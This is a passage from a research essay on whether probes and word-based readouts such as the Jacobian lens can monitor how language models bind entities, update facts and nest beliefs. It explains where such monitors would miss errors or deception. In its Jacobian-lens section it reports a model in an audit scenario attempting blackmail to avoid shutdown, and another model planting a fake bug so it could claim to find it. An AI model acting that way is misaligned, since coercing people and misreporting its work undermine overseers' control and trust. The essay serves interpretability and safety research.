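These results suggest how a probe that read only position would fail. Suppose it reads a group's number with normally distributed error of standard deviation σ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In the middle of a list, it would be wrong about 1% of the time with σ = 0.2 and 62% of the time with σ = 1. With σ = 1, 78% of the errors would pick one of the two adjacent groups.

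With σ = 1, the error rate at the ends of the list would be only 31%, because the first and last groups have a neighbour on just one side. Some of the weakness in the middle would therefore appear even if σ were the same everywhere. But in the fitted equation the positional signal was also wider in the middle than at the end, so the extra neighbour explains only part of the weakness.

The probe could also be confidently wrong. Suppose the true group is 10 but the reading is exactly 11. If σ is 1, the probability that group 11 is correct is about 40%. A probe calibrated on short lists, where σ might be 0.2, would put that probability above 99.99%. A confidence threshold set on short passages would then let through many of the errors it was meant to catch.

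*Mixing Mechanisms* partly tests this prediction by training linear probes to identify a group's position from activations in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle ones overlapped heavily, and the overlap increased with the length of the list. This supports only the first step of the prediction, because the probes identified positions and did not have to pair a person with an attribute. No one seems to have tested whether a propositional probe outputs neighbours in the middle of a list, or how confident it is when it does.

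A propositional probe might do better than this calculation suggests, because it compares two tags and doesn't use the group's number. If the tags at "Ann" and "pie" both drift from 10 to 11, they still match. The probe would make errors only when the two tags drift apart, and the experiments don't show how often that happens.

There is also reason to expect it to do badly, because its binding subspace came from passages about two people, where position is nearly always enough to find the answer. The subspace may therefore contain little of the lexical and reflexive information that models rely on in longer lists. A developer could check this inference by recomputing the subspace from the middle of longer lists.

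A developer could also train a probe to read the lexical information directly, by predicting the name that goes with an attribute instead of the entity's place in the order. In the patching experiments, this information was at the entities' own tokens, in layers 12 to 19 of Gemma-2-2b. The probe's errors shouldn't favour neighbours in the list, but it might confuse similar names. There is some evidence that models themselves don't have this problem, since Ravulapalli and Chadha found that similarity between entities' vectors hardly helped to predict a model's errors.

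Long logs could weaken both kinds of probe. Adding filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, reduced the lexical mechanism's influence on Gemma-2-2b's answers. Positional information almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. In a long task's log, the entities most at risk of being mistaken for one another may be those that appeared early but not first. Larger models might do better, since position had a stronger influence in the larger Qwen models.

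If a probe identifies a neighbouring entity instead of the correct one, the model may have made the same mistake. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* investigates this kind of mistake in monkeys that remember the colours of an upper and a lower item. The researchers used trials that the monkeys probably got right to predict the neural activity for the correct and swapped pairings. They then measured where the activity on each swap trial fell between the two predictions. The same comparison on a language model, using passages with known facts, could help to distinguish misbinding by the model from misreading by the probe.

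## What does a probe read after a fact changes?

The facts stayed the same in nearly all the passages so far, but they change in this one: "The key is in Box A. The coin is in Box B. Swap the contents of the two boxes. Where is the key?" The answer is Box B, although the coin is the only object described as being in Box B.

A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could work out the new arrangement as soon as it reads the swap, and store the key with Box B. Or it could keep the old pairings and apply the swap only when someone asks. Suppose the key and Box A share order tag 0, and the coin and Box B share tag 1. In the second case, the swap is a rule that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. When asked about the key, the model starts from 0, applies the rule to get 1, and retrieves the box with tag 1, which is Box B.

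In both cases, a probe that reads the first sentence should return In(key, Box A). Today's chatbots run on models that only attend backwards, so the later swap can't affect the activations there. The probe would then return Box A while the model answers Box B. Unfaithful output produces the same mismatch, so the monitor would flag a correct and honest answer. This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have run a propositional probe on passages in which facts change.

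The two accounts differ on whether the new pairing exists anywhere before the question.

### Models that read in both directions

An older result seems to contradict the prediction. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* trained linear probes to read each beaker's *final* contents from the tokens that described its *initial* contents, which came before the instructions to drain, pour or mix. The probes got 75% of beakers right for both models, BART and T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would give 63%, so the probes did pick up some of the changes. But they got every beaker right in at most 14% of texts.

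The models also used this information. The researchers took a text that emptied only the first beaker and replaced the activations describing the second beaker with ones from a text that emptied only the second. After this change, 75% of the instructions T5 wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts.

The models' architecture explains the contradiction. BART and T5 read their input with an encoder, in which every token can attend to the whole text. The representations of the tokens that describe a beaker can therefore include what happens to it later. These experiments show that a language model can represent an updated state, but not where to find one in a model that only attends backwards.

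### Two studies of boxes

Two studies from 2026 looked for the updated state in models of that kind. Both used versions of a task by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster in which objects move between boxes. They tested what a box contains, but the question here is which box contains the key, so applying their findings takes a small extrapolation.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on passages about seven boxes and up to 12 operations that put, removed or moved objects (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*). Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At this last "the", they trained one set of linear probes to give the location of every object, and another to detect only whether each object was in the box named in that sentence. On objects that the passage mentioned, the first set was right less than 30% of the time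 for CodeLlama-13B (chance is about 12%). The second set was right almost 90% of the time (chance is 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The model needs only the answer at the last token, so it could have represented the full arrangement elsewhere. The researchers also probed the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", for what that box contained at that moment. For CodeLlama-13B, the probe found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects it predicted were there. At the final "the", these figures were 63% and 57%. Accuracy at the box number was still 88%, because most objects are not in the box and a probe that always predicted "absent" would also score well.

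This is decent evidence against a running update, but it has two weaknesses. First, the probes at the box numbers read only the last layer, and probes on a middle layer might have done better. Second, the models weren't very good at the task. With the kind of prompt used for probing, CodeLlama-13B gave completely correct answers in less than 30% of passages and Llama-3.1-70B in at most 56%. They might have lacked an updated state only because they track objects badly.

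The second study is less open to this objection. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on passages with three boxes and one swap. For example, a model might read that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and that the contents of R and S are swapped. It is then asked what Box R contains. Both Gemma models always ranked the right object above the other candidates.

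They traced the answer by patching activations between prompts that differed in one detail. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, in the later layers, while information about which box to look in went through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had built a new arrangement at the swap, information about the sock should have travelled with the updated Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence had some effect on questions about Box R, but patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect, and did so for all three boxes. So the model has some information about the swap before the question, but seems to work out most of the pairing afterwards.

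Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads (the attention units within each layer) that do this. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads behaved like a pointer. When they copied this group's attention weights into the original run from a prompt whose answer was the first object in the list, the score rose for the rabbit, the first object in the original list. In a control where only the objects differed between prompts, copying the weights barely changed the score of the other prompt's object. This group of heads was passing on an address, as in the earlier experiments on static facts.

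It is less clear how the models encode the address. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting these heads' queries from one binding ID to another changed which ID got the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift. In Gemma-3-12B the figures were 4% and 8%, and in the Llama models only shifts to the keys had much effect. So there is better evidence that the models share a strategy than that they encode the address in the same way, and a probe built on Gemma-2-9B's queries would probably not transfer to the other models.

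Neither study found a complete updated arrangement, and both found that the model collects the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters. Their agreement on this main point is more convincing because they used different models, operations and methods.

Transformers can do it the other way, though. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes an algorithm that combines neighbouring changes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that

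a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> = (a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>)(a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub>),

where each *a* is one reshuffling. Each layer doubles the number of changes it covers, so eight swaps take three layers. In a model that worked like this, a probe could read the combined effect of all the swaps at the last one, before any question. Tang and colleagues tested for step-by-step processing across layers and didn't find it. They suspect that the difference arises because their passages name the objects that each operation affects, which lets a model get by without tracking. Our key and coin are a harder case, since the swap sentence names neither.

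### When the model applies the change wrongly

Tang and colleagues found that models handle removing an object differently from adding one. The models mark a removed object with something like a "removed" tag, which makes them less likely to name that object no matter which box the question is about.

This suggested testing the models on instructions that should change nothing, such as "Remove the key from Box B" when the key is in Box A. On such passages, CodeLlama-13B left the object out of the box it was really in 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When the text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time.

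A probe could easily miss this error. Probes read the state of an object and its box more accurately at the box number than at the object's name. But erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back, while erasing it at the box number didn't. The more accurate probe was therefore reading information that the model didn't use. A monitor built on that probe might correctly report that the removal concerned Box B, while the model continued as if the key had been removed from Box A.

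### Old values and new ones

If a model keeps every old pairing, the old ones might also interfere with the new. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier learning disturbs the recall of later learning.

People have this problem too. In *Updating of working memory*, Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) had participants remember letters or patterns at several locations and replace them up to 20 times. Participants made a replacement faster when a discarded item returned to its old location than when it appeared in a different one, so they must have kept some memory of the outdated pairing of item and location.

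A replaced value can have little effect on people's answers. Taylor, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources*, showed 12 people three coloured discs, then replaced one disc's colour. When asked about that disc, people reported the old colour in 10 of 288 trials (3.5%). In the other trials, they remembered the new colour about as precisely as when they had three colours to remember, and more precisely than when they had four, which suggests the old colour was no longer taking up space in memory.

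One theory of how people do this treats removal as *unbinding*. According to *Removing information from working memory with a delay*, the memory model SOB-CS weakens the connection between an item and its context by running the learning rule in reverse. In a tensor product, this would mean subtracting the old pair and adding the new one:

T′ = T − **r**<sub>A</sub> ⊗ **f**<sub>key</sub> + **r**<sub>A</sub> ⊗ **f**<sub>coin</sub>.

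If the system subtracts an inaccurate copy of the key, some of the old pairing remains and other memories suffer.

A transformer can't delete the entries it has stored for earlier tokens, but it can give them very little weight. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every stored entry takes part in every later attention computation.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys (labels such as "visual art") and asked for the latest value of every key. Each key received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one when there were few updates, but came from much earlier in the stream when there were more.

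Simple dilution of attention would produce a similar curve. Suppose that a key has had N values, and the latest one's attention score is higher than each of the others' by *m*. Its share of the attention is

e<sup>m</sup> / (e<sup>m</sup> + N − 1).

With *m* = 4, this is 96% for 3 values, 53% for 50 and 12% for 400. The middle of this curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of N. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and Sun gave all of one key's updates before starting on the next, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed.

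Telling the models to forget a key's earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and in many of the remaining errors they gave values from just before the instruction. Adding a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values helped much more. Asking for fewer keys also helped. With the length of the stream fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked about two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% when asked about 46. A monitor that asks about one fact at a time should therefore do much better than the main results suggest.

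*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of a key in the same streams. After 50 values per key, the models still gave the first value correctly 96% of the time, which is behavioural evidence that old pairings survive many updates in a usable form. At 300 values, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did worse on the latest value overall, whereas in people new learning usually disturbs old memories more than the reverse. When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their answers were earlier values of the same key, and most of the rest gave no value.

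The models differed widely. On a scale that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. So proactive interference isn't an inevitable result of using a transformer, although Wang and Sun had suggested it was. Neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026.

Interference causes the opposite problem for a monitor from the one in the key example. If the model answers "Box A" because the old pairing overrode the new one, a probe on the first sentence will also return Box A, so it won't reveal the error, just as it wouldn't reveal misbinding.

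### Where to read the current state

The table gives the best guess for a model that only attends backwards. The layer numbers are for CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Tokens | Layers | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| "key" and "Box A" in the first sentence | Any | The original pairing |
| The sentence that describes the change | About 5 to 10 for removals | The change itself, without the resulting arrangement |
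| The last token of the question | About 15 to 25 | The order tag of the answer |
| The last token of the question | About 30 to 40 | The answer |

A probe for the current state should therefore read the end of a question, in the middle or late layers. If nobody has asked a question, a developer could copy the context, add "Where is the key?" and probe the copy. But the added question could make the model work out something it hadn't worked out before, so the reading shows what the model would conclude if asked. An agent that is about to open a box has to find the key without being asked. The last token before the agent names the box would be a natural place to probe, though neither study tested this.

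The late layers are easier to read but less useful, because a probe there may only repeat what the model is about to output. The middle layers could be more informative. A probe could read the order tag there, then look up which box has that tag in the original sentence. It would then use the old pairing as the model seems to, but nobody has built one.

A monitor could also avoid questions by reading the original pairings and each change, then applying the changes itself. It would report that the key is in Box B. But it would report the same for a model that had failed to apply the swap, so it would be tracking the contents of the boxes rather than the model's beliefs about them.

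## What happens when relations are nested?

The key has so far appeared only in plain statements of fact. Now consider "Ann believes that Bob told Cy that the key is in Box A." This sentence doesn't say where the key is. It doesn't even say that Bob told Cy anything, since Ann could be wrong. In the notation used earlier, it means

Believes(Ann, Told(Bob, Cy, In(key, Box A))).

Relations are *nested* when one proposition fills a role in another, as in "Ann believes that Bob told Cy that the key is in Box A." A flat list would record only that Ann believes something, that Bob told Cy something and that the key goes with Box A. "Bob told Cy that Ann believes that the key is in Box A" would produce the same list.

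A monitor that works from such a list may credit the model with a claim that the model only attributes to someone else. Given "the user believes that the model plans to deceive her", the monitor could report the plan and raise a false alarm. Real deception is also nested. A model that deceives a user about where the key is represents the key as being in one box and intends her to believe that it is in another. A flat list would contain both boxes but would not show which one the model believes holds the key.

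### What nesting costs

Tensor products can represent nested propositions exactly, because the filler of a role can itself be a grid. We build the sentence from the inside out:

- p<sub>1</sub> = thing ⊗ key + place ⊗ Box A
- p<sub>2</sub> = teller ⊗ Bob + hearer ⊗ Cy + message ⊗ p<sub>1</sub>
- p<sub>3</sub> = believer ⊗ Ann + belief ⊗ p<sub>2</sub>

Each role multiplies the size again, so if a filler has *f* numbers and a role has *r*, an item that lies *k* roles deep needs *f* × *r*<sup>k</sup>. With 100 numbers for each filler and role, the size grows quickly:

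| Proposition | Roles around "Box A" | Numbers needed at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in Box A | 1 | 10,000 |
| Bob told Cy that the key is in Box A | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Ann believes that Bob told Cy that the key is in Box A | 3 | 100,000,000 |

Grids of different sizes can't be added entry by entry, so the network also needs a separate block for each depth. An activation of 5,120 numbers could hold all three blocks only if each filler and each role had at most eight numbers, since 8² + 8³ + 8⁴ = 4,672.

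To find where Ann thinks Bob said the key was, a probe queries with "belief", then "message", then "place". If roles overlap, the query also picks up crosstalk from other paths, with a strength equal to the product of the overlaps at each level. For example, if "believed" and "doubted" have a dot product of 0.6, and so do "said" and "denied", a query for what Ann believes Bob said also returns what she doubts he said at a strength of 0.6 and what she doubts he denied at 0.36. Such a probe should therefore mostly confuse reports that differ at a single level. This prediction follows from Smolensky's formula, but no probe experiment has tested it.

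Vector symbolic architectures avoid the growth in size. In Gayler's scheme, the sentence expands into a sum of five terms, one each for Ann, Bob, Cy, the key and Box A. Multiplying this sum by the three roles on the path to Box A recovers Box A, along with four scrambled terms that act as noise. If the system keeps exact sums, the amount of noise depends on how many items the structure contains, not on how deeply they are nested.

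Depth does matter if the system rounds each sum back to 1s and −1s before using it as a filler. If every proposition has three terms, each entry of the rounded sum agrees with a given term three-quarters of the time, which is a correlation of 0.5. Each further level halves the correlation, to 0.125 for an item three levels down and 0.0625 for one four levels down. With 1,000 entries per vector and 16 candidate fillers, Frady and colleagues' formula predicts that the system will pick the right filler about 97% of the time at three levels and 59% at four.

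A system can avoid both problems by storing the inner proposition separately and using a short label for it as the filler. A language model could easily do something similar, because the words "the key is in Box A" have their own activations, and the rest of the sentence needs only a pointer to them. But then a probe that reads only those activations might detect the claim but not whose claim it is.

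### Several copies of one relation

Nesting is also difficult when the same relation appears twice, as in "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that the key is in Box A." Shastri and Ajjanagadde's original synchrony network had one set of units for each relation, so the "thinker" unit would have to fire in step with the units for both Ann and Bob. The firing pattern would then no longer distinguish Ann's thought from Bob's.

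Mani and Shastri (1992), in *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony*, argue that people need several copies of a relation even for effortless inferences. If John loves Mary and Mary loves Tom, we immediately see that John may be jealous. They gave each relation *k* sets of units, with a switch that sends each new fact to a free set. Once all the sets are full, the network ignores any further facts about that relation. Shastri and Ajjanagadde had argued that a reasonable value for *k* was around three.

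The number of distinct entities has a separate limit, which is the length of the firing cycle divided by the window within which two units count as firing together. With a 25-millisecond cycle and a 5-millisecond window, for example, the network could keep track of five entities.

On this account, a fourth "thinks" would be lost completely, while the other three would stay exact. Items beyond the number of slots are lost in the same way, but losing a level of nesting can turn a report of someone's belief into a different report that still makes sense. A language model has separate activations for each "thinks", so it doesn't necessarily have this limit.

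### How deeply can people nest?

*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) measures a task's difficulty by how many variables a person must relate at once. "Bob told Cy something" relates three: the teller, the hearer and the message. The paper puts the usual limit at about four. People can handle larger structures by working through them in parts or by treating a whole proposition as a single chunk, but chunking makes the relations inside the proposition temporarily inaccessible.

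In 2005, Halford and three colleagues tested this limit with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on all the others. People can't easily split such a problem into parts. Participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

The sentence about Ann has five items, but chunking lets most people understand it easily. A reader can treat "the key is in Box A" as one message and never has to relate more than three things at once.

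Centre-embedded sentences are much harder:

- "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died."
- "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died."

Both describe the same events, but a reader of the centre-embedded version has to hold three nouns in mind before any verb shows what they did. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that people rated sentences like this no worse when the middle verb phrase was missing. So the difficulty seems to come from unfinished bindings rather than nesting itself. The sentence about Ann should be easier because it adds each layer at the end. But if a reader did lose its middle layer, the result would be "Ann believes that the key is in Box A", a plausible sentence that could easily be false.

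People also do worse on questions about beliefs as the nesting deepens, according to a review of earlier studies in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026). But readers can answer some deeply nested questions without following the whole chain of beliefs. If Ann, Bob and Cy all think that the key is in Box A, then "Box A" is the right answer however many of them the question mentions. In one study, performance dropped sharply when the researchers blocked such shortcuts, so tests of language models need to block them too.

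### How models track what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a language model tracks beliefs. In a typical story from the paper, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing. In some stories, extra sentences state whether each character can see what the other does.

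They propose that the model answers using *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two places, an earlier token and a later one. The copy at the earlier token acts as an address and the copy at the later token as a pointer. When attention matches them, it brings forward whatever is stored beside the address. For the question about Carla's cup, this happens twice:

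1. The model gives each character, container and drink an order tag, so Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first" of their kind.
2. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to "coffee", as an address. The drink's own order tag is stored beside it.
3. At the end of the question, it assembles a pointer from the tags for Carla and the cup. Attention matches this to the address and returns the tag "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
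4. That tag becomes a new pointer, which leads back to the second drink and returns the word "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

If one character can see another, the model uses a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. The model stores a tag at the sentence describing who can see whom, and later uses this tag to add the observed character's knowledge to the observer's.

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using 80 pairs of stories per experiment. In the first four rows of the table, the unpatched answer is "coffee". In the last three, it is "unknown", because in the unpatched story the character can't see what the other one does.

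| Activations replaced | Source of the replacement | New answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final token | A story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, where the answer is "tea" | "beer" | 34–52 |
| The final token | The same story | "tea" | After 56 |
| Both drinks | The original story with its two sentences reversed | "beer" | 33–38 |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | A story in reverse order with new drinks | "beer" | 20–34 |
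| The sentences about who can see whom | A story where the character can see | The drink | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | The same story | The drink | After 31 |
| All of these tokens together | The same story | The drink | From 10 |

The top row is the most convincing because "beer" is wrong in both stories, so the patch can't have copied an answer. In the reversed story Carla's drink comes first, and the patch apparently carried the tag "first drink", which picked out the beer in the original story. When applied a few layers later, the same patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the final token contained the word itself.

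The last three rows support the visibility lookback. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the sentences about who can see whom or only the question had no effect, but replacing both worked. We would expect this if the address was in one place and the pointer in the other, since changing only one would leave them mismatched. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback probably retrieves the observed character's order tag, but say they can't determine this from stories with two characters.

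The models they chose were good at the task:

| Model | Correct when no one sees anyone else | Correct when the story says who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (not analysed further) | 72% | 31% |

The two other large models gave similar patching results, so the mechanism probably isn't specific to one model. All the patching experiments used stories that the model had answered correctly, so they can't show what happens when it fails.

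However, these results are weaker evidence about belief than the title suggests. When the characters can't see each other, the right answer is whatever the named character put in the container, so a model could answer by storing "Bob, bottle, beer" as a flat fact. The visibility stories require more, but each character still either knows what is in a container or doesn't, so nobody has a false belief. The study also includes a smaller set of experiments on BigToM, a benchmark that does include false beliefs. The patches worked at similar layers there, but the model kept the information in different subspaces, so a probe fitted to the stories about drinks would probably not work on BigToM.

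The mechanism may also have trouble with more characters. In stories with three characters, containers and drinks, all three models succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none succeeded consistently when some characters could see others.

All the questions concern one character's belief about a container, so the experiments test only one layer of belief. They don't test nested cases, such as what Ann believes about what Bob said.

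### When a belief conflicts with reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested false beliefs directly. In a typical passage, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. They asked the model for either Anna's belief or the truth, and used Distributed Alignment Search to find directions that controlled the answer.

They found directions that control which colour the model gives, and they call these a *value slot*. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, at 87% to 95% of their usual strength in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. So the slot seems to hold "blue" or "red" without marking which colour is only a belief. But according to one description in the paper, the swap happens as the model answers, and it would be less surprising for both kinds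 of question to share directions at that point.

Other directions, at the end of the question, determine whose version of the colour the model retrieves, and Steele and colleagues call them a *router*. When they copied the router's part of the activation from a passage about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It never gave the colour from the other passage. Removing the router's directions in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore uses the router in normal operation.

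A probe that reads only the value slot would return "blue" and "red" for the cup without showing which the model accepts as true. However, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activation at the colour word distinguished beliefs from facts perfectly at every layer from 1 to 28. Its success at layer 1 suggests that it may just detect nearby words such as "believes" or "reality". Detecting such words could be enough for a monitor in many cases, but it might fail if the text opened with "here is what Anna thinks" and then gave a page of plain statements.

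The text does not have to state Anna's belief. When the model had to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, the answer still depended on much the same slot. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing whom the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues also tested second-order beliefs, but the evidence there is weaker. In one task, Ben thinks that the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time before instruction training and 94% afterwards. The model may have lacked only the right cue before that training, since even then it scored almost perfectly when the prompt walked it through the two steps.

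"Blue" is also what Ben thinks, so a model could ignore Anna and still be right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* warns about this kind of shortcut. The shortcut also weakens a patching result from the same task, in which the slot for first-order beliefs controlled second-order answers at 90% of its usual strength. We would expect the same result if the model were only answering a question about Ben.

Another experiment avoids this problem by using a story about deception with three colours, so that what Ben believes differs from what Anna thinks he believes. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router, and neither router could replace the other. This is better evidence that the model represents the extra layer, although it comes from a single model.

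Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found the same pattern in other nested contexts:

- a past belief, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue"
- a painting of a photograph
- a photograph of a painting
- a painting that someone has a belief about

In each case, the nested context used the same value slot as the simpler one, with 88% to 97% of the usual control, but had a separate router. At least two models showed the separate routers in every case. The models tested on a wider range of sentences had trouble with "might". When one sentence said what someone might believe and another said what they did believe, these models often gave the actual belief for both.

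Steele and colleagues leave open whether the router for a past belief has separate parts for "past" and "belief". A monitor's developers would need to know, because if routers have reusable parts, a probe trained on "believes" and "told" separately might work on "believes that Bob told". If they don't, each combination would need its own router, so ten kinds of context would need 10 routers at one level of nesting, 100 at two and 1,000 at three.

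The number of objects seems to be less of a problem, at least for large models. Several commercial models made no errors on passages in which up to eight objects each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. These tests measured only the models' answers, so they don't show how well a probe would work.

### What a flat probe should get wrong

A propositional probe trained only on flat facts should report the innermost proposition as if the passage had stated it as fact. Given "Ann believes that Bob lives in Laos", it should return LivesIn(Bob, Laos). It cannot output "Ann believes", and it was not trained to treat such sentences differently. This prediction comes from the theory of nesting and the probe's lookup rule. Nobody seems to have run a propositional probe on nested beliefs.

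The grid that Dai and colleagues (2026) found should have the same problem, because neither the entity number nor the relation number identifies the person who holds the belief. "Laos" would be in the same cell whether Bob lives there or Ann only thinks he does, unless the model also uses directions outside the grid.

The shared value slot supports this prediction, since it suggests that models store believed and real values in much the same form. The linear probe that separated beliefs from facts is evidence that the failure can be avoided. A developer could add a second probe to detect whether each proposition is a belief, a report or a plain fact, and keep anything that isn't a plain fact off the list of the model's own beliefs. To handle the sentence about Ann, though, the monitor would also have to recover who holds each belief and the order of nesting.

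The experiments so far cover the following cases:

| Question | Layers around the fact | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | 0 | Probes and patching |
| Where does Ann believe the key is? | 1 | Patching in several models, and a linear probe in one that separates beliefs from facts |
| Where does Ann believe Bob thinks the key is? | 2 | Patching, with each main result from one model |
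| Where does Ann believe Bob told Cy the key is? | 2, of different kinds | None for this combination |

A useful test would give every layer a different answer. Suppose the key is in Box C, Bob told Cy that it was in Box A, and Ann believes Bob told Cy that it was in Box B. A probe for the model's own belief should return only Box C. If it returns Box A, it has dropped the layer for what Bob said. If it returns Box B, it has dropped both that layer and the one for Ann's belief. Researchers should also ask the model about each layer, because a probe can't recover a distinction that the model didn't make.

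## Do readouts in words preserve who did what to whom?

English can express the layers of a nested belief, which a flat probe's output cannot represent. A monitor that described activations in words could therefore, in principle, report any belief, including who intends to deceive whom. Researchers released several such tools in 2025 and 2026. Some return a list of words, and others write whole sentences.

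### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, returns a list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later:

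1. Take the activation **h** at one layer and token. Compute how much a small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final-layer activations, at that token and later ones. These sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many tokens in a thousand prompts. Call the average J.
3. Multiply J by the matrix W<sub>U</sub>, which the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of W<sub>U</sub>J is the direction for one word.
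4. To read a new activation, rescale J**h**, multiply it by W<sub>U</sub> and list the highest-scoring words.

The list often contains words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from the middle layers contains "spider". Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts, so the model uses these directions.

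Only a few words are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of up to about 25 word directions **v**<sub>w</sub>, with weights a<sub>w</sub> that can't be negative:

**h** ≈ Σ<sub>w</sub> a<sub>w</sub>**v**<sub>w</sub>.

They call this sum the activation's *J-space* component. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations, but they argue it works like a shared workspace for reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. The lens may not suit small models, since a post titled *J-Lens* found the lens did worse than a simpler method at 33 of 34 layers in two versions of GPT-2.

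In safety audits, the lens revealed assessments the model had not written down. One test casts Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. The lens gave "leverage" at the affair emails and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also gave "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

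But the word "fake" in a readout can mean either that someone is trying to deceive the model or that the model is trying to deceive someone. It appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had forged, and when Opus 4.6 planted a made-up bug in a codebase so that it could report finding one. The researchers could tell from the transcripts which role the model had, but they couldn't have told from the word alone.

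Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are bound, and they leave open whether the workspace has structure that the lens misses. The formula doesn't settle this. A sum of word directions has no order, like the bag of features that Greff and colleagues described, but its weights could still show which role each word has. For example, the word for the deceiver might always have a larger weight than the word for the deceived.

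### Testing the lens on role reversals

*A Bag of Concepts?* tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Dawlah and colleagues wrote 600 sets of four sentences, in which one person is either the agent or the patient and comes either first or second. This prevents a probe from succeeding by labeling the first person as the agent. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. One set gave these results:

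| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The model got all four right, so it represented the roles somewhere. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the role from different parts of the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

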